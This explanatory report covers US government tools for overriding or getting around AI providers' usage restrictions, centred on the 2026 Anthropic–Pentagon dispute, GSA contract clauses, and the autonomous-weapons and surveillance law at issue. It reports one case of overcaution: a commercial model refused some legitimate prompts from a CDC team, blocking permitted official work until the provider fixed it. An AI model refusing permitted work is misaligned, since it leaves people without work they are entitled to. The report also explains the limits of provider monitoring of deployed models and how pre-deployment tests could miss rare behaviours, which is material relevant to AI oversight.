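# Government powers to compel or bypass private AI providers' usage restrictions

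## What a usage restriction is and how a government can respond

A usage restriction is a limit that an AI provider sets on what customers may do with its model. For example, a provider may let customers use a model to write software or search through documents, but not to help build a chemical weapon. Governments buy many of the same models as everyone else, and sometimes they want a use that the provider forbids. They can then negotiate or buy from another provider, as any customer can. They can also use powers that ordinary customers don't have, such as barring the provider from public contracts or ordering it to supply its model.

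The fullest test of those powers so far is a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (here "the Pentagon"; since September 2025 it also calls itself the Department of War). Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for a wide range of military and intelligence work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, attacks in which software rather than a person picks the target and strikes it) or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract term that allowed every lawful use. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a statutory finding that someone could tamper with a supplier's product to harm government systems.

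Much of what the public knows about the technical arrangements comes from the lawsuits that followed, above all from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled largely for Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington later ruled for the government in a parallel case.

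### Contract, training and monitoring

A provider can place a restriction in the contract, in the model's training or in software around the model. Anthropic uses all three for the commercial version of Claude.

The provider lists forbidden uses in the contract. Users of Claude accept a usage policy that rules out certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready," as the California court quoted it. A clause can forbid a purpose, such as mass surveillance, and it then covers the whole program even if each query looks innocent on its own. The clause works only if the customer complies, or if the provider learns of a breach and can respond by suspending service, ending the contract or suing.

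Developers can build a usage restriction into a model by training it on examples and feedback until it declines certain requests. The refusals are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy has them. Whether a trained model refuses depends on what the request contains, which often does not show the request's purpose. An analyst who asks for a summary of one man's movements over a month may be looking for a kidnapper, or may be sending the same query about a million people in turn, and the single request would look the same in both cases. Training is also imprecise, so a model can decline requests its developer meant to allow and comply with requests its developer meant to forbid.

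On commercial Claude, safeguards monitor traffic in real time, detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. Monitoring software that processes many requests together can detect the million-person pattern that a model judging one request at a time would miss. But whoever runs the software decides who reads the results and whether it may block anything.

### Hosted models and delivered models

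How much these layers can stop depends mostly on whose computers run the model. A provider that hosts the model itself can scan prompts, block a request, close an account the same day or swap in a different model. It can enforce its contract terms in practice as well as in law, because it has a fair chance of noticing a breach and can then cut off service.

When the provider instead delivers a copy of the model, the customer or a contractor runs it on its own network. Trained refusals still work because they are part of the copy. The provider can monitor use only as far as the customer allows. The contract binds the customer as before, but the provider can no longer see a breach or switch anything off.

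Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users, works in this second way on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. It kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout.

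Judge Lin called those two bans "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic cannot enforce them technologically, since it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene or change the model's behavior. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Nor can Anthropic push an update as an ordinary software vendor might, because a deployed Claude model is static and changing it means training a replacement.

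So if a military unit had used Claude Gov for one of the forbidden purposes, Anthropic would probably not have known and could not have stopped it. The model's general training might have led it to decline some requests, but the two limits did not depend on such refusals.

The Pentagon fought hard over a clause that nobody could enforce by technical means, partly because officials who honor their contracts have to follow it anyway. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael had described this as an approval role in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy itself, and treated the call as an offer to make an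 exception to that policy. Both accounts can be right, because a commander who obeys the contract has to make the call, but nothing technical stops one who ignores it.

Anthropic keeps real influence only before delivery, when it decides how to train each new version and whether to supply it. The Pentagon's argument shifted to this stage during the litigation. In a memorandum dated March 2, 2026, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do so. The government did not rebut that evidence, and its lawyers argued instead that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance."

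Cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before they approve it for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The testers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. A behavior that appears only in rare conditions could plausibly go undetected in such tests, but this is true of any provider's model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

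A restriction did stop a government user at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with partner companies and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in their briefs. Judge Lin found no indication that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix. The incident is decent evidence that built-in limits can wrongly block legitimate official users, who then have to wait for the provider to fix the problem. Claude Gov is a different product with different safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about it.

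### Six responses

A government that dislikes a restriction can respond in six ways. It can buy on other terms, redefine the use, replace the provider, exclude the provider, compel supply, or seize what it needs.

Buying on other terms means making a contract without the restriction. The government acts as a customer, so its leverage is its money and the provider can refuse.

Officials can redefine the use by describing the activity differently, without changing the contract. For instance, they might conclude that a program critics would call mass surveillance is foreign intelligence collection, and so falls outside a clause against mass surveillance. The provider may notice and object if it hosts the model, but with a delivered model it may never have the chance to dispute the description, because it does not see the program.

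Replacement means moving the work to a competitor or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters users can download and run without the developer's servers. Even Judge Lin, who found most of the measures against Anthropic unlawful, described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice."

Exclusion goes further than replacement, in which a government just stops buying from a provider. To exclude a provider, a government makes a formal finding against it, and that finding can also bind other companies. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon's label blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Two US statutes are relevant to exclusion. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) covers purchases for national security systems, the information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar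 functions. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines risk more broadly.

Compelling supply is close to the opposite of exclusion, because the government orders the provider to deliver. The provider still owns and runs its business. The main US statute for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. In a seizure, the state takes the property itself, such as the model's parameters or the data center that runs it. The state then no longer legally needs the provider's cooperation, though it would probably still need some of the provider's engineers.

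| Response | Provider's consent | Statute | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying on other terms | Needed | Ordinary purchasing law | Not needed |
| Redefining the use | Not needed, unless the contract gives the provider a say in its meaning | None for the new description, but the use must be lawful | Not needed |
| Replacing the provider | Needed only from the new provider | Ordinary purchasing law | Not needed |
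| Excluding the provider | Not needed | A specific one, such as section 3252 or section 4713 | Not needed, though urgency can shorten the procedure |
| Compelling supply | Not needed | A specific one, such as the Defense Production Act | No declared emergency, but a national defense purpose |
| Seizure | Not needed | As a rule a specific one, with compensation to the owner | Usually war or a declared emergency |

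Real cases combine these responses. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, asked Anthropic for new contract terms, as any customer might. But he attached two threats, exclusion as a supply-chain risk and compulsion under the Defense Production Act, and consent given under such threats is hardly voluntary. Three days later Hegseth announced the exclusion and in the same statement told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. President Trump warned the company of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. This amounts to exclusion with a period of compelled supply, and neither announcement named a statute for the compulsion.

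### How US courts check an agency

A US court decides whether to undo one of these measures by applying administrative law, which governs how public agencies act. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, so an official who excludes a company must cite a statute and follow its steps. Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress.

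A company that an agency has harmed can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise unlawful. The court reviews the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it acted, and decides whether that material permitted the decision. It does not make its own judgment about whether the company is dangerous. Explanations that lawyers supply afterwards do not normally count. If the company brings a constitutional claim, such as retaliation (official punishment for protected speech), the court can also consider evidence from outside the record.

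Judges also defer to the executive on national security, meaning they accept its judgments more readily than in other areas. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in April 2026 that it does "not lightly override" the Pentagon's judgments in that field. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* quoted that line with approval. Courts that defer still have some room to question whether the security reason is the real one, and much of the disagreement between the two Anthropic courts is about how much.

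Anthropic's challenge is before two courts because the Pentagon used two statutes. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic under section 3252 and also made a finding under section 4713, according to the D.C. Circuit order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The 2018 Act that contains section 4713 lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days of receiving notice of an exclusion (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). The section 3252 challenge started in a California trial court, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Neither appeals court has to follow the other's rulings.

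### The Anthropic dispute by date

The negotiation dates come from the California court's findings. The litigation dates come mostly from two entries in Clearinghouse, a public database of US court cases: *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for the California case and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for the Washington case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. |
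| Fall 2025 | In talks about GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, the Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions. Anthropic agrees to drop most of them and keeps two. |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. |
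| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses. |
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the supply-chain designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic. |
| March 3–4 | Hegseth signs the formal findings, and Anthropic receives notice the next day. Also on March 4, Michael emails Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." |
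| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
| March 9 | Anthropic files suit in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit. |
| March 26 | Judge Lin blocks the measures before her with a preliminary injunction. |
| April 2 | The government appeals the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which later puts the appeal on hold until the Washington case ends. |
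| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considers the case. |
| May 19 | The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument. |
| August 27 | Judge Lin gives final judgment, largely for Anthropic, and sets aside the section 3252 designation. |
| September 25 | A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks for en banc review, a rehearing by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit. |

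The October petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His reason was that the full court had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on questions of executive power.

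The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still pending in October 2026. Clearinghouse's summary of that case, which covers events through that month, mentions no separate appeal against the August judgment. Until a higher court intervenes, the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic remain void, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713.

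## Buying only on "any lawful use" terms

The US government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer can. The leading case is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). A 1936 statute required companies that sold goods to the government to pay their workers at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality. Frances Perkins, the secretary of labor, had drawn the localities for the steel industry very widely, and a group of steelmakers sued. The Supreme Court held that they had no grounds to sue, because nobody has a right to sell to the government. A company that disliked the wage condition could sell to someone else.

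Officials who insist on "any lawful use" terms rely on the same principle. They require providers to drop their usage restrictions or lose the contract.

Congress and the courts have added some limits since 1940. Bidders can protest a term that restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, agencies that buy commercial products should stay close to customary commercial terms where practicable. AI companies customarily attach usage policies to their products. The First Amendment gives contractors some protection against losing work because of what they say. But none of these limits requires an agency to buy a product whose terms it dislikes.

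### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth made the principle a standing instruction in his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). He also gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add an "any lawful use" term to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

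The memorandum binds officials, not companies. A provider takes on the obligation only when it signs a contract with the new language, and Hegseth could presumably waive his instruction for a supplier he wanted.

The instruction's reach depends on what counts as buying AI services. It clearly covers a developer that licenses a model to the Pentagon. It also seems to cover a logistics company that sells the Pentagon a planning tool built on someone else's model, although that company cannot pass on wider rights than the developer gave it. It probably does not cover a shipbuilder whose engineers use Claude for their own paperwork, because the Pentagon is buying ships. The wording does not specify whether officials had to renegotiate existing contracts. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the term to cover its contractors and subcontractors as well as itself, according to the U.S.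 District Court for the Northern District of California.

An "any lawful use" term mainly changes who judges a use. Under a contract with usage restrictions, a Pentagon lawyer has to ask whether a planned use is legal and whether the contract allows it, and the provider has a say in the second question because it wrote the restrictions. Under an "any lawful use" term, only the question of legality remains, and the government's own lawyers answer it first. The provider can still argue that a use is illegal and therefore outside the license, but it is unlikely to learn of the use once it has delivered the model to the government. Courts also seldom hear cases about classified programs, because the people affected rarely know about them.

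Suppose an agency buys location records from data brokers and has a model assemble a movement history for every adult in a city. Under Anthropic's restriction, the company could object to this as mass surveillance of Americans, whether or not it is legal. Under an "any lawful use" term, the company would have to show that the program broke the law, which may be difficult because US agencies have bought such records without warrants for years. Amodei made this point in the negotiations, writing that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance, which existing law "was not written to address." Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, whose limits come from the law and elected leaders.

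Defense One (2026) similarly read the terms to mean that the use of AI in weapons would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

The memorandum does not settle what happens when a model declines a request. A license to use a model for every lawful purpose does not guarantee that the model will comply. Officials at another agency tried to address this two months later.

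### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchasing for much of the federal government. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, it released a draft contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, a contractor would give the government a free and "irrevocable" license to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The provider could not withdraw access midway over a use it disapproved of, but it could decline the next contract.

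GSA's draft clause treated a restriction differently depending on whether it was in a usage policy, the software around the model, or the model's training. The clause would have overridden any usage policy or other term from the contractor or the model's developer that conflicted with it. Under a separate rule covering filters and other surrounding software, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies. GSA made an exception for training, so nobody would have had to retrain a model or alter its weights (the trained parameters).

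A developer would therefore probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked questions about explosives, but could have left in place a model's trained refusal to answer them. A provider determined to keep a limit would have had a reason to move it from the contract into the model's training. That might have left the government worse off, since trained refusals are less precise than a contract clause and can block work that nobody meant to forbid.

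The draft allowed an agency and a contractor to revise the license paragraph for a particular order. But it made contractors responsible for the compliance of the developer of any model they used, even if that developer had signed nothing. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though its own rights came from a click-through agreement it could not negotiate.

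According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, industry objected to the license for any lawful purpose, to a ban on foreign AI components that included open-source ones, and to GSA's informal procedure. GSA extended the comment period and published a heavily revised draft on June 17. The draft dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the rule against refusals. Its new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed for them. An agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims could no longer rely on the license to profile the claimants as well.

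The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license in its August 3 comments but still objected to obligations that developers of open-weight models could not meet. The June draft also limited providers because, as Pullin and colleagues noted, the parties could no longer revise terms order by order without the contracting officer's written authorization.

A July 2025 executive order also put pressure on vendors' limits. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles," which include truthfulness and ideological neutrality. GSA wrote the principles into both drafts. The March draft asked contractors for commercial efforts to comply, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. Officials could have cited the principles against a model whose content rules made it decline political or social questions. Pullin and colleagues advised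 contractors to keep a record of refused queries in case of such a dispute.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it became effective on October 19. Will does not list the return of the broad license or the rule against refusals among the changes since June, but does list a softer rule on bias, which requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

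Two of the final terms directly concern providers' restrictions. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, though a usage policy would conflict with the June license much less than with the March one. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently regards some of the provider's limits as part of what it is paying for.

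Civil liberties groups were mostly relieved. But in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the duty of objectivity, which an administration could interpret broadly, left "a little bit of room" for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor." The government also kept the right to suspend the use of models at any time and to test them for "unsolicited ideological content," which GSA did not define.

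GSA set November 6 as the date for adding the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies order commercial products. Companies on the Schedule have little room to negotiate such additions. According to the law firm Bradley (2026), GSA sends all of them the same modification, and they risk losing their contracts if they don't accept it within 60 days. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is due to follow.

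### From negotiation to debarment

An agency that cannot get the terms it wants has several ordinary tools, and it needs stronger grounds for the harsher ones.

The government needs no legal grounds to negotiate, and the main drawback is the time it takes. The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from Anthropic by negotiating, with the company giving up all but two of its restrictions. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if the two sides could not agree.

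If talks fail, the agency can let the contract run out. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called this a routine decision open to any buyer who dislikes a vendor's terms. The agency makes no finding against the company and owes it nothing further. It may have to wait for the contract to end, however. Anthropic's two-year agreement had about 17 months left in February 2026. But the agreement's $200 million was a ceiling, so the Pentagon could probably have cut its spending much sooner.

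Termination for convenience is quicker. Standard federal contracts let the government stop the work at any time if doing so serves its interest, even if the contractor hasn't breached the contract. The government pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. To challenge the decision, a contractor generally has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, which is hard. The disruption is often a bigger problem for the agency than the payment, as the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude suggests.

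The government can also terminate for default (in commercial contracts, "for cause"), but only if the contractor has failed to perform. The contractor may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination counts against it in later bids. A provider that holds the government to a restriction in the contract has not failed to perform, so it is hard to see how a dispute like Anthropic's could justify termination for default.

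Suspension and debarment shut a company out of new contracts across the executive branch. Officials can suspend a company on adequate evidence of misconduct, usually during an investigation or court case. Debarment generally lasts up to three years, and officials must show that it is more likely than not that the company committed fraud, seriously failed to perform or gave some comparable cause. The company gets notice and a chance to respond. Federal purchasing rules allow exclusion to protect the government but "not for purposes of punishment," as Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out. Refusing a proposed contract term is not misconduct. The government used the supply-chain statutes against Anthropic rather than trying to debar it, and section 3252 lacks the usual hearing rights.

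In June 2026 Trump made companies that keep usage restrictions more likely to lose their government contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that their missions depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this and related policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

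It is unclear whether a restriction like Anthropic's would trigger this instruction. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from using a model it had already delivered, so in one sense it lacked the "capability." But a contractual ban prevents a use if officials obey it, and Trump named contract clauses as one way to carry out the policy. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal to sign would not be enough to trigger the instruction.

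An agency can lose in court even over a mild measure if it had no legal basis for taking that measure. In August the California court ruled against most of the civilian agencies that had cut off Anthropic. Each could have decided for itself to stop buying Claude, but they had acted on Trump's order, and the court found that they had violated a statute that bars sanctions imposed without legal authority.

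### How much leverage the money gives

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying, Anthropic would have lost less than 1 percent of that revenue.

Anthropic's business with other government contractors was worth far more. In the California case, it estimated that if it could no longer deal with federal agencies or defense contractors at all, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." The table's figure of at least $2 billion is an interpretation of that phrase.

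| Loss to Anthropic | Amount per year | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% |
| All business with federal agencies and defense contractors | At least $2 billion | At least 14% |

On these figures, the wider loss is at least 20 times the direct one. The $2 billion is based on Anthropic's own estimate, which it made while asking a court for relief, so it may be too high. The percentages are also rough, because Anthropic was growing fast. If its 2026 revenue came to $28 billion, for example, both would halve, but the ratio between the two losses would stay the same.

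Before the March injunction, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, supply Anthropic's computing. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that if those two companies had obeyed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity," Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to operate.

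Civilian agencies have even less direct leverage than the Pentagon. Until October 31, 2026, they could get Claude for $1 per user under a deal with GSA (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). An agency gains little by threatening not to pay that price, since the provider is presumably selling to gain a foothold and build its reputation.

Ordinary purchasing gives the government only part of the larger leverage. The Pentagon can require unrestricted models for the work it pays for, including work by subcontractors. A contractor that needs such a model for Pentagon projects may find it simpler to use the same one everywhere, and a provider with restrictions would then lose some private business. But the Pentagon cannot use a purchasing term to control which AI a contractor uses for other customers. Hegseth tried to do this by decree, and the California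 court struck down the ban. The lawful pressure on Anthropic therefore lay somewhere between the two rows of the table.

### Whether the terms drive companies away

Vendors and their lobbyists often argue that strict contract terms will push commercial companies out of the government market. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said that even GSA's final clause had areas that "could hamper technology companies from participating." Palantir, a large defense software contractor, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. In the California case, trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but these effects came from Anthropic's exclusion, not from contract terms.

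These warnings are fairly weak evidence of deterrence, because they come from parties with an interest in softer terms and are forecasts rather than counts of companies that left. GSA's response is somewhat stronger evidence. After reading the comments on its March draft, the agency dropped the two provisions that most limited providers' restrictions, which suggests that it took the risk of losing vendors seriously. The risk is probably greatest with small companies like the one in Baker Botts's example, since they would have to make promises about models they do not control.

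The counterargument is that Anthropic's rivals accepted "any lawful use" terms. If the terms repelled leading developers, the Pentagon should have had more trouble finding one. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a contract for classified work the day after the ban, although it said the contract kept red lines much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's acceptance is imperfect evidence, however, because the government had just shown what could happen to a company that refused.

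The government seems to lose little by insisting on such terms when several developers offer models of similar quality, but it loses more when the company that refuses has something the others lack. Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. In April, while the dispute was in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

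## Redefining the restricted use

A government can leave a usage restriction in the contract and still do much of what the provider meant to forbid. Officials may read a key term, such as "mass surveillance," more narrowly than the provider did. Some restrictions only repeat current law and policy, so the government can loosen them by changing the policy without the provider's agreement.

Both of Anthropic's limits can be read narrowly, because "autonomous" and "surveillance" have technical meanings in US military policy and law that differ from their everyday meanings.

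### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, officially defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that finds its own way to a particular column of tanks chosen by an officer is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

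In a semi-autonomous system, software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected. The classification therefore depends much more on who selects the targets than on how much of the work is automated.

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

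The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels" in the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized it for carrying this ambiguity over from 2012, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. The phrase could mean that a person approves every target, or that a commander chooses an area and a time window within which the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. The second reading fits the directive better because it requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended.

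The firmer requirements are procedural. Weapons must pass realistic tests and a legal review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The officials need not review semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

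The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, and it does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out. A language model that recommends targets from a data center may well not count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

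The definition may change. In his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that (White House). A week later, Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could weaken testing and human judgment, leading to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July and called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing categories. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline.

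Hegseth can issue the new text without a vote in Congress, whatever it contains. If a provider's contract forbids only what "Department policy" forbids, he can change the provider's limit at every annual review.

### What counts as surveillance

In everyday speech, surveillance means watching people or compiling records of what they do. US law has no single definition that broad. It mostly regulates particular ways of obtaining information, so an agency that obtains the same information another way may face much weaker rules.

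The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) defines "electronic surveillance" as the use of a device to intercept communications or monitor people in certain listed circumstances. An agency that buys the location history of a person's phone has intercepted nothing and installed no device, so the purchase is generally not electronic surveillance under the act. Yet the location history may reveal more about the person than a wiretap would.

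The Constitution might still protect that person. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location history from a phone company. But the police had demanded those records, and the Court did not address records for sale. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The Pentagon's intelligence manual counts information that the public can buy as "publicly available."

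Agencies also obtain Americans' data while pursuing foreigners. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agency gets the American's message too. Government lawyers call this incidental collection because the American was not the target, but the amount collected can be large. A special court approved rules that let agencies keep some of these messages and search them for an American's name.

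A program's purpose also matters. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work outside FISA. It allows agencies to collect and keep information about Americans in certain categories, including foreign intelligence. A database of information about Americans can therefore be part of a foreign intelligence program if the agency is using it to look for a foreign spy's contacts, for example. The agency itself states the program's purpose, at least at first.

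So an official could truthfully report that the Pentagon conducts no unlawful domestic surveillance while it analyzes bought or incidentally collected data on a great many Americans. Trump's June memorandum has the same gap, because its ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" does not restrict authorized surveillance. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. The privacy group EPIC complained that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)).

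Anthropic also had a concern that does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." A model working on its own can follow links between people much faster than an analyst can check whether each person is American.

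### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's contract for classified work is the best public example of limits that rely on existing law. OpenAI published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added new terms on March 2, after widespread criticism. The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract itself permits use for "all lawful purposes" and then adds the terms below. The last column is an interpretation of the published wording.

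| Subject | Published term | If the government loosens the law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (February) | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or policy "requires human control" | The limit loosens too |
| Other high-stakes decisions (February) | The model will not make those that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | The limit loosens too |
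| Weapons testing (February) | AI in weapons must undergo rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | The limit probably stays, because the reference has a date |
| Intelligence (February) | Handling of private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules | The limit loosens too |
| Monitoring Americans (February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | The limit mostly loosens too |
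| Law enforcement (February) | No domestic use except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law | The limit loosens too |
| Domestic surveillance (March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with bought data | The limit probably stays |

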